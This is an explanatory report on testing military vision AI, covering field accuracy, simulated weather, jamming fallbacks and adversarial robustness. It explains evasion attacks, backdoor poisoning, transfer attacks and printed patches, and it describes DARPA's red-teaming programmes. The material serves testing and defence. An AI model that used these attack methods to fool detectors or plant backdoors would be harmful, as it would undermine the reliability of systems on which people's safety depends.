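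Testing with NRTK would probably not have predicted this problem. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists an unfamiliar viewing angle as a risk but offers no simulation of it, and software cannot easily turn a photograph of a missile's side into one of its top. DataEval could have revealed the problem with less effort. Its diversity measure shows how evenly a collection of images is spread over a recorded factor, and if every training image came from an oblique angle, the score for angle would be zero.

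Project Maven's models had similar trouble whenever they moved to new terrain. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that models which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects differed and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, gives their earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%.

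Snow caused the next collapse in accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same figures. Bloomberg put Maven's accuracy in snow at about 30%. Manson has since added that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%, and that the models also failed to recognise tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not be used to assess damage. The Maven team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks, and suppliers retrained the models. The scores then began to recover, but this took time in a war whose first weeks mattered a great deal.

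These numbers all come from Manson's reporting, so they do not confirm one another independently. The reporting does not give the number of images tested or define accuracy, which could mean recall, precision or something else. The 84% for humans is especially hard to interpret because Manson says the team had struggled to establish a human baseline. Still, the pattern is consistent across desert, jungle and snow, and it matches what Simpson described. Background and viewpoint did at least as much harm as anything that obscured the picture.

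A system whose detection rate has recovered can still produce many false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to clear them.

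More recent results are mixed. The US military began collecting many images of Chinese ships in 2023, and its models can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, as officials demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want, and that on boats with a single camera one drop of spray can interrupt tracking. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, is more optimistic. Its *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) argues that computer vision is now mature and that slow institutions are holding it back. It bases this on detecting changes against a known baseline and on watching objects persistently, but both tasks usually give the model time to learn a place, and Maven did worst when it was first used somewhere new.

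### How well simulated fog predicts real fog

Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the simulated changes made by its toolkit, NRTK, as "indicative rather than authoritative" and rules out using them as the only evidence that a model works. As of February 2026, Kitware had verified that the software calculated correctly and gave the same output each time, but it was still collecting real degraded images to check whether the simulated ones looked realistic.

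One reason to expect differences is that degrading an existing photograph in stages does not reproduce effects that occur together. When a real camera takes a picture, the air blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise. Software that blurs a finished photograph also smooths away the noise already in it, which can leave the image with less noise than a real one. NRTK's standard settings assume ordinary colour images, so thermal cameras and radar need their own settings. Its haze simulation can imitate light snow in the air, but it cannot lay snow over a field and a parked tank, which would also change the background. Its list of risks includes dirt on the lens, cloud and interrupted video without offering a way to simulate them, and does not mention smoke by name.

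Testers could measure the gap between simulated and real fog by filming the same road from a mast on clear and foggy days, recording the visibility, and adding simulated fog of equal density to the clear images. If a detector's recall were 95% in clear air, 85% in simulated fog and 70% in real fog, the simulation would have reproduced only 10 of the 25 percentage points lost. It might still be useful for choosing between suppliers, provided their detectors ranked in the same order in simulated and real fog.

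*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that training self-driving systems with artificially altered data made them more robust to real glare, raindrops and blocked views, so simulated damage must resemble real damage in some way. It also concluded that tests on datasets and in simulators are necessary but not sufficient, because they miss how one mistake affects the next image, as when a car steers slightly wrong and its camera then records a different view of the road.

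An image model's score can also be a poor guide to how the whole machine will perform. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), one type of noise reduced the score of a model that labels parts of a road scene from 0.66 to 0.43. With the same noise, a driving system still completed 86% of its runs in one environment and 98% in another, compared with 100% in both without noise. But in the first environment, average steering jitter rose from about 3% to 45% even in the runs it completed.

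The evidence supports using NRTK mainly to find possible weaknesses. If a model's performance drops steeply in simulated haze, testers have a good reason to film in real haze, though the model may only be reacting to an artifact of the simulation. Steady performance is weaker evidence, because the simulation may have left out whatever makes real haze difficult.

### When sensors fail

Wear, like rain, can degrade a camera's images. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) tested detectors that combine a colour camera with a thermal one, and damaged the two images separately. Most faults were graded from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (the worst simulated failure), while a blackout was either on or off. Some tests used kinds of damage that had not occurred in training, which is important because a model trained on simulated dead pixels may cope with dead pixels and nothing else. The faults approximated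 documented failures of thermal cameras but were not matched to a particular sensor.

A second camera is most valuable when the two fail independently. If each is out 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be out only 1% of the time. If half of each camera's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power fault or mud on a common window, the figure rises to about 5%. Tests often omit shared causes. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) covers ten ways a sensor can fail, but with only one sensor damaged at a time, and leaves shared-cause failures to future work. A battlefield test should include them, since an explosion that cracks one lens may well crack the other.

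### Jamming and the fallback

Because of jamming, many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without radio. Manson told The Wire China that the cables are not expected to work in a war over Taiwan, and that the argument for autonomy comes from jamming. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation. In April 2024 a source told CNN that some Ukrainian long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could strike within metres of their targets despite jamming. An analyst explained that such a drone can navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map. These accounts show that armed forces have adopted the technique, but a tester would also want to know how often it works with and without jamming.

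What a drone does when it loses a signal is called its fallback. Each fallback depends on something else that may also have failed.

| What the drone has lost | Possible fallback | What the fallback depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Fly back to the launch point | Knowing its own position |
| Satellite navigation | Estimate its position from motion sensors | A short outage |
| Satellite navigation | Compare the camera's view with a stored map | Visible ground that still looks like the map |
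| Radio link and satellite navigation | Circle, then land | Enough battery and somewhere safe to come down |

The length of the outage matters because position errors from motion sensors grow over time. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is roughly ½*bt*². With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. A one-minute jamming test would therefore overstate how well this fallback works in a longer outage. Map-matching does not drift in the same way, but it uses a camera, so snow or smoke may disable it together with the target detector. Testers therefore need some runs that combine bad weather and jamming.

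A fallback test first measures how long the drone takes to detect that it has lost its link. At 20 metres per second, a drone that waits five seconds before treating its link as lost will travel 100 metres. If it waits only a tenth of a second, every brief interruption may send it home. Testers should cut the link during take-off, search and attack, because the safe response may differ between these phases, and they should also weaken it gradually. Switching off the radio in software is cheap and easy to repeat, but real jamming often lets some data through, and the drone may receive half a command or a frozen image.

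Testers should also restore the link after jamming it, to see whether the drone resumes an attack that an operator approved before the signal failed. Civilians may have arrived since then. The test plan has to state the right behaviour beforehand, such as discarding the approval after 30 seconds, so that testers can check the drone's log against it.

The most serious change occurs when a drone that loses its link continues without its operator. A detector whose alerts are 80% correct may be good enough while an operator checks each one. Once jamming cuts the link, the same detector would direct one attack in five at the wrong object. The earlier tests measured the detector with an operator checking its alerts, so a drone that will attack without a link needs a separate requirement and separate trials.

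All these fallbacks start only when the drone detects that an input is missing. If an opponent replaces the satellite signal with a false one, the receiver keeps reporting a position, and the drone may navigate by it without starting a fallback.

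## Testing against deliberate deception

An opponent can deceive a trained model, much as a false satellite signal deceives a receiver. A detector may then miss a tank on a clear day even though the camera and radio are working. Unlike fog, which affects easy and difficult scenes alike, an opponent looks for the change that most harms the model's performance, so testers have to look for it too.

### Four kinds of attack

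An attacker can interfere with a model during training or after deployment. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* distinguishes four threats.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker does | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In service | Alters the input so that the model gets it wrong | Hiding a vehicle from a drone's detector |
| Poisoning | During training | Tampers with the training data | Teaching a model to ignore one type of lorry |
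| Extraction | In service | Copies the model by studying its answers | Practising evasion on the copy |
| Inference | In service | Learns about the training data from the model | Finding out which vehicles the other side has photographed |

Ordinary tests are poor at catching one form of poisoning, the backdoor. Suppose 200 of a model's 100,000 training images show tanks with a certain symbol, all labelled "lorry". The model may recognise ordinary tanks but label any tank with the symbol a lorry. Testers cannot find the backdoor using images without the symbol, so withholding the test data from the developers, as Project Maven did, does not help. Testers also have to trace where the training data came from. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs in service.

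NIST also describes attacks on availability, including inputs that a model takes unusually long to process. The Army's hypothetical vehicle detector must alert an analyst within two seconds, so a delay could do as much harm as a wrong answer. Most research on image models concerns evasion, though people who attack language models often use manipulated instructions instead.

### What the attacker knows

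In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send it inputs and read the answers, which may be confidence scores or just labels. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Even black-box attacks can be practical, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

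Some attackers can fool a model without querying it first. They train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real one. These inputs often work on both because models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between their categories.

An enemy can't normally send pictures to a detector inside a flying drone and read its output. But a drone that crashes behind enemy lines may contain the whole model. Developers also often start from a public model and adapt it, which gives an opponent a similar model to practise on.

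Testers often assume white-box access, even if no enemy is likely to have it, to find the worst case. They write a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. A robustness score means little without a threat model, since a detector that withstands small changes in brightness may fail against a printed pattern.

### How small changes add up

Evasion uses the same mathematics as training. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the change, the attacker's problem is to

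maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*

An input here is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit *ε* is the most that any input can change. With *ε* = 0.01, that is 1% of the scale, which a person would hardly notice.

A program can search for the best *δ* in small steps. It calculates whether raising or lowering each input would increase the loss, moves every input slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds *ε*, and repeats. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

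The simplest kind of model shows why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker lowers the score fastest by reducing every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one, each by the full *ε*. The score then moves by

*ε* × Σ|*wᵢ*|

A colour image of about 180 by 180 pixels has roughly 100,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and *ε* is 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 100. Each input contributes only a tiny part of this, but all the changes push the score in the same direction.

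Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. A test with random noise could therefore miss a weakness that lets an attacker move the score about 300 times as far.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this linear explanation and used it to build a fast one-step attack. With *ε* = 0.25, a large change that still left handwritten digits readable, a neural network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Similar networks trained on random noise still misread between 86% and 90%.

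The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an original image and its attacked version fall in regions where the network behaves differently, and that the network is much less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic still explains why many small changes can add up to a large one.

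### From stored images to real vehicles

An attacker who alters a stored image controls every pixel, but has less control over a printed pattern in a real scene, which reaches the model through the air and a camera. A drone may see the pattern from the side or from twice the expected height, and cloud may dull its colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a distant camera may blur away fine detail. A pattern that fools the model in one photograph may therefore fail in the next, so the attacker needs one that works across many angles, distances and kinds of light. Fewer patterns meet this requirement, and those that do are usually weaker.

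Simulation results are a poor guide to results outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared three arrangements of printed patterns against a detector that finds vehicles from above. The arrangement that did best in simulation, cutting the detector's confidence by about 86%, was not the one that did best outdoors. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3, so an enemy who knew less would probably do worse.

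Testers can draw the wrong conclusion from both digital and physical trials. An attack that works on stored images may be impossible to carry out in the field, and a pattern that fails outdoors one afternoon might work in different light.

### What testers get from ART, HEART and Armory

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free software library of published attacks and defences, so testers don't have to program each one from a research paper. It has 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, according to LF AI, the Linux Foundation group that took over the project from IBM in July 2020. ART covers all four threats in the table above and works with images, sound, video and tables of data.

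The toolbox offers more choice than most military testers need. IBM therefore worked with the JATIC programme on a version for defence uses such as drones and surveillance, as *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes. This version, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), contains selected ART methods, which its documentation sorts by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and how much knowledge they require. HEART follows the MAITE interface, records information about each test for quality control, and has a graphical version for people who do little programming.

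Armory manages whole experiments. It tests a defence against known attacks in a set scenario, and lets another team repeat the experiment or change part of it. Many of its attacks come from ART. CDAO listed both Armory and ART among the JATIC tools in 2024.

A tester of the vehicle detector might use HEART to attack the same images at several values of *ε* and plot recall against *ε*. Suppose recall falls from 96% to 60% at *ε* = 0.01 and then stays at 60% however large *ε* becomes. Recall should eventually fall to zero, because an attacker with no limit on the changes could turn every image plain grey. The plateau is therefore a sign that the test is faulty, not that the detector is robust, and the attack program has probably got stuck.

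Athalye and colleagues listed this and four other warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the attack missed.
- A larger *ε* does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these five signs suggests that testers need a better attack before they report a score. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that some faulty tests show none of them, so their absence is weaker evidence that a test is sound.

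### What GARD set out to do

Armory came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that DARPA (2019) launched because existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. Its standard example of deception was a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's *GARD* lists three aims for the programme: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways of testing those defences.

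Researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies worked on the tests. By December 2021, DARPA (2021) had noticed that developers often believed a defence would work against a whole range of attacks, then found that it failed when the attack changed slightly. Google contributed "test dummies", defences with known faults that researchers could practise finding. GARD also released APRICOT, a collection of images for studying printed patterns in real scenes, and paid for improvements to ART.

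DARPA wound down GARD in 2024, having requested $10 million for it that fiscal year and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks and had given some of its tools to CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek warned that a suitable sticker could still make a model misclassify a tank "as a school bus".

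The article gives no test scores for the defences, and even state-of-the-art defences in this field still fail often. GARD's more lasting contribution was probably its test software. Developers can now check claims of robustness more easily, but nobody can yet guarantee robustness against deception in general, as the programme's name suggests.

### How the main defences work

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, the developers minimise the loss after the worst change they can find:

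minimise over *θ*: the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters. The program has to attack each batch of images again as the parameters change, which makes training much slower. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment, training this way cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network remained overconfident, averaging 81% confidence in the answers it still got wrong. A network trained this way also learns to resist mainly the kind of change it meets in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds.

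Detection adds a second model that flags suspicious inputs and leaves the original unchanged. A drone could send a flagged image to a person or ignore it. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both models. An opponent could also try to trigger so many false alarms that operators switch the detector off. Purification, a related defence, tries to remove an attacker's changes from the image before the model processes it.

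Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of at least *pA* and every other answer has a probability of at most *pB*. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter the result:

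*R* = *σ*/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The strength of the noise is *σ*, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The system estimates the two probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet.

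The radius of 0.64 allows only small changes when they are spread over many inputs, because it limits the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. In an image with 100,000 inputs, an attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly could move each input by only 0.002, about half a brightness level out of 255. The earlier attack, which moved every input by 0.01, has an overall size of about 3.2, five times the radius. A pattern that covers 1% of the image and changes each input there by 0.5 has an overall size of about 16.

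The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a smoothed model can consistently give the wrong answer. The noise hides detail and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Stronger noise can enlarge the radius, but may shrink it if the leading answer becomes less certain.

### Defences that fell to new attacks

Researchers have published many other defences, and most of those that specialists examined closely have failed. Athalye and colleagues studied nine from a leading 2018 conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the attacker's calculation fail, for instance by adding steps with no usable slope or by making the model's answers partly random. Images that could fool the models still existed, but the attack programs could not find them. The team developed new methods for estimating the missing slope and broke six of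 the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect, and a model trained that way still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for one specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. They got past all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Their attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to theirs.

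Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they kept every defence they initially selected, which means the result does not come from leaving out the ones that survived.

Standard tests have also lowered many published scores. One such test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that its developers ran it on more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Defences that adjust themselves while in use have done little better. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found that none of those it examined significantly improved on a fixed defence, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. *Auto-ART* also reports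 that purification with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, failed as a defence in 2025 once researchers calculated the attack correctly.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences later proved ineffective. It also tests whether AI agents can break such defences. One agent broke 75% of 24 defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of 51 defences in researchers' original code, where the best agent broke 21%. These agents used models that are now far out of date, so current ones can probably do much better. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. If agents can learn to design them, military testers without a specialist on hand could check a supplier's defence more thoroughly, but an enemy who had captured the defence could use the same method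 to find its weaknesses.

A robustness score of 70% means that the tester's attack failed on 70% of the images. A better attack might succeed on more of them, so a buyer should treat the score as an upper limit on the model's real robustness. If a contract names one fixed attack, the supplier also has an incentive to build a defence against that attack alone.

### The best results so far

Researchers usually compare defences on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. The attacker can normally change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255 of their range, or about 3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attacks on this and similar tests. The 98 models tested on CIFAR-10 classified an average of 53% of attacked images correctly. The most robust of them classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of ordinary ones correctly.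 On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the average model got 47% of attacked images and 73% of ordinary ones right, even though the attacker's changes could be only half as large.

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images without adversarial training, and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Because the model is partly random, the attack had to average over several runs, here 20, to find the best direction for changing each image. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs for purification defences, after earlier tests with too few exaggerated their robustness. More runs might lower these scores too.

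Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 is right 99.5% of the time, and Bunzel's most robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Part of that difference comes from the models' designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate across the four tests.

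Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model is more accurate overall only when more than about 7% of images are under attack. A military buyer might accept the loss even if attacks were rarer, because an enemy would choose to hide its most valuable vehicles, and average accuracy gives every image equal weight.

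Even the 76% score applies to only one kind of attack. A 2023 study that Talluri cites tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the worst result, the models did worse than random guessing. None of these scores come from tests on military images.

### Do pixel-level attacks matter in war?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that research on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. An opponent who can change every pixel by 3% but do nothing else makes the mathematics easier but is unlikely in a war. An enemy would have to break into a drone's computer or data link to alter the pixels in its video, and could then delete the detections instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*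 (2025) judges that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for someone who already has access.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that works for the US military, reached a similar view of physical attacks in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They found many attacks meant to hide objects infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much about the model and had no practical way to deliver the attack. They pointed to older methods as the alternative, which are cheap and also work on human observers. An army can hide a tank with paint and nets, or draw fire with decoys, without knowing which model the other side uses.

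Civilian experience mostly supports the sceptics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites researchers and practitioners who summed up their findings as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Gradients are the slopes that guide an attack program. In the second half of 2020, a face-recognition service used by American state agencies recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. NIST says these included the use of masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later got past the same service with wigs.

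Others regard the danger as real. In 2019 Harvard's Belfer Center named the military as one of five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that all six of the most-studied attacks could apply to systems in use. They agreed with the sceptics that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than is realistic. But armed forces, unusually, face opponents with large budgets, captured equipment and years to prepare. RAND's finding also concerned hiding objects, and an enemy may find false alarms just as useful.

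The better argument for testing pixel-level attacks is that they reveal weaknesses an enemy might exploit in another way. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a trained model to a Potemkin village because it works well on ordinary images but fails on unusual ones. An enemy can present a model with an unusual image without using mathematics. Maven's models failed to recognise tanks without turrets, and nobody had removed those turrets to deceive them. If an attack program finds that changing one small part of a vehicle makes the detector miss it, testers can cover that part with ordinary netting and check whether the detector still finds the vehicle. Sometimes it will, because the weakness may exist only in exact patterns of pixels.

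The sceptics have the stronger case about what enemies will probably do. DARPA's *SABER*, the summary of a later programme, reports that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons calls for robustness against "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which describes a camouflage net much better than a 3% change to every pixel. A supplier who reports only a high score against pixel-level attacks has not shown that the detector can find a tank under a net.

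That is a reason to spend most test-range time on paint, nets and decoys, but the attack software is still worth running because it uses stored images and costs little by comparison. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommended that Air Force testers attack the AI component as well as run the usual cybersecurity tests. It also called strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

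## Testing whole systems in the field

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to find out whether attacks on AI work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explained that in most earlier demonstrations researchers had controlled the data and could look inside the model, so the results were a poor guide to real operations. DARPA concluded that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". SABER's red team attacks complete vehicles and drones on test ranges, whereas earlier researchers mostly attacked models on a computer.

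### Why laboratory results may not carry over

A detector is only one part of a drone. Suppose a printed pattern makes the detector miss a lorry in 80% of video frames, which would count as a strong attack in a laboratory. The drone's tracking software processes frames in groups of ten and reports a vehicle if the detector found one in at least three of them. If the misses are independent, the software reports the lorry in 32% of groups. At 30 frames per second, the drone therefore has a 69% chance of reporting the lorry within one second and will almost certainly report it within ten.

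However, real misses are not independent. The pattern might work perfectly from the south and not at all from the east, in which case the lorry stays hidden until the drone turns. The driver wants to know how long that will be, but nobody can work it out from the 80% figure alone.

Other parts of the system also tend to protect the machine when a camera is confused. A thermal camera may not detect the colours that confuse an ordinary one, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, responds to shape. Other software then plans the route, and a crew or remote supervisor may notice something odd and take over.

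A whole system also gives an opponent more places to interfere. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel managing SABER, complained that people had "overly focused on the model". An opponent can also tamper with the sensors, the data links, the stored training data or the surroundings, and an error in one part can spread to others. For example, a vehicle may stop for an obstacle that isn't there even though its engine and steering work.

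DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treated laboratory results as "a large upper bound" on what attacks would achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single known attack such as a printed pattern, which usually gets weaker outdoors, but doubtful for attacks in general. Bastian (2025), in a slide briefing for bidders with the same title, noted that nobody had yet combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model itself. An enemy who did so might do more damage than any laboratory study has shown.

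### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known field evidence is a story that Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Paul Scharre, who recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). For six days, engineers used a group of Marines walking around to improve software for detecting people. On the seventh day, they put the robot carrying the software in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a long way off and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked along disguised as it.

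The story is good evidence that a detector can work on walking people and still miss a person in a box, since one success is enough to show this. The explanation also fits what engineers know about training, because the software had presumably seen many people walking and none somersaulting. The Marines did not need an attack program or any knowledge of the model's parameters.

The story is weak evidence of how often such tricks work. Scharre's account doesn't say how many ordinary walkers the robot detected that day, so the detector may simply have been poor. Only eight Marines took part, and those in pairs shared a method. They had also spent a week in front of the robot, which most enemies could not do. People retell the story because it is funny, and it probably would not have reached a book if the robot had caught six of the eight. Current detectors may do better, which a tester could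 check cheaply by repeating the challenge with a modern detector, more people and a control group who simply walk.

### What SABER will attack

DARPA wants SABER to produce a model for a standing red team, with trained people, shared software, written procedures and a way to add new techniques as researchers develop them. Bastian's eventual aim is a software agent that studies a system and recommends which tools to use against it.

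DoD has an established process for testing ordinary cybersecurity. Testers first look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation and later attack the system as an enemy would. Bastian told bidders that DoD had no equivalent for AI and also lacked a suitable test ground, adequate tools, and guidelines for certifying a red team.

The Army does red-team its robots in a looser sense. Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* describes how the Project Origin team identified moments when its experimental robots did especially well, then used those moments to develop ways of countering robots. This can improve tactics, but it differs from trying to deceive a robot's AI.

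SABER covers "discriminative" models, which interpret sensor data, but not generative AI. DARPA chose two kinds of machine that armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself over rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
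| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Contractors develop the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single kit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and research centres, plans and carries out the attacks. The contractors and the government team together form the red team. The blue team built the vehicle or drone and keeps it running during the exercise.

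The red team can use physical objects, attacks on the model, cyber techniques and electronic warfare, but only to affect the AI. It may not take over a vehicle's steering directly, but it may interfere with the camera so that the AI steers the wrong way. This rule keeps SABER from repeating ordinary cyber tests. An enemy would take over the steering if that were easier, so a vehicle that does well in SABER could still be easy to stop.

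The red team starts without passwords, a copy of the model or a hidden way into the system. It then works with varying amounts of information. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means the team cannot even query the model.

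Comparing these levels may be the most useful part of the plan. If a vehicle loses 30% of its speed to a white-box attack and 2% to a black-box one, keeping the model secret is worth considerable effort. If it loses 30% to both, secrecy provides little protection and the developers have to change the vehicle.

### One exercise, step by step

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four field experiments of about a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. An experiment with the ground vehicle might go like this, with invented numbers:

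1. The red team surveys the system. It studies general information about the vehicle, its sensors and the source of its training data, and lists the places where an opponent could interfere.
2. It chooses its tools, comparing their likely effect, cost and preparation time. Here it picks a board with a printed pattern, which soldiers could put up in minutes.
3. It plans the runs with the range staff. They fix the route, the number of runs and the measure of success beforehand, and agree when a supervisor should stop the vehicle for safety.
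4. The vehicle drives the route 12 times with the patterned board beside the track, 12 times with a plain board of the same size and 12 times with no board. The staff mix up the order so that changes in light and weather affect all three groups alike.
5. The team measures the effect on the mission. The vehicle averages 20 km/h with no board, 17 km/h with the plain one and 15 km/h with the patterned one.
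6. The team reports its findings to the blue team, which retrains the model or changes the vehicle. The red team then repeats the attack and tries to find a way around the repair.

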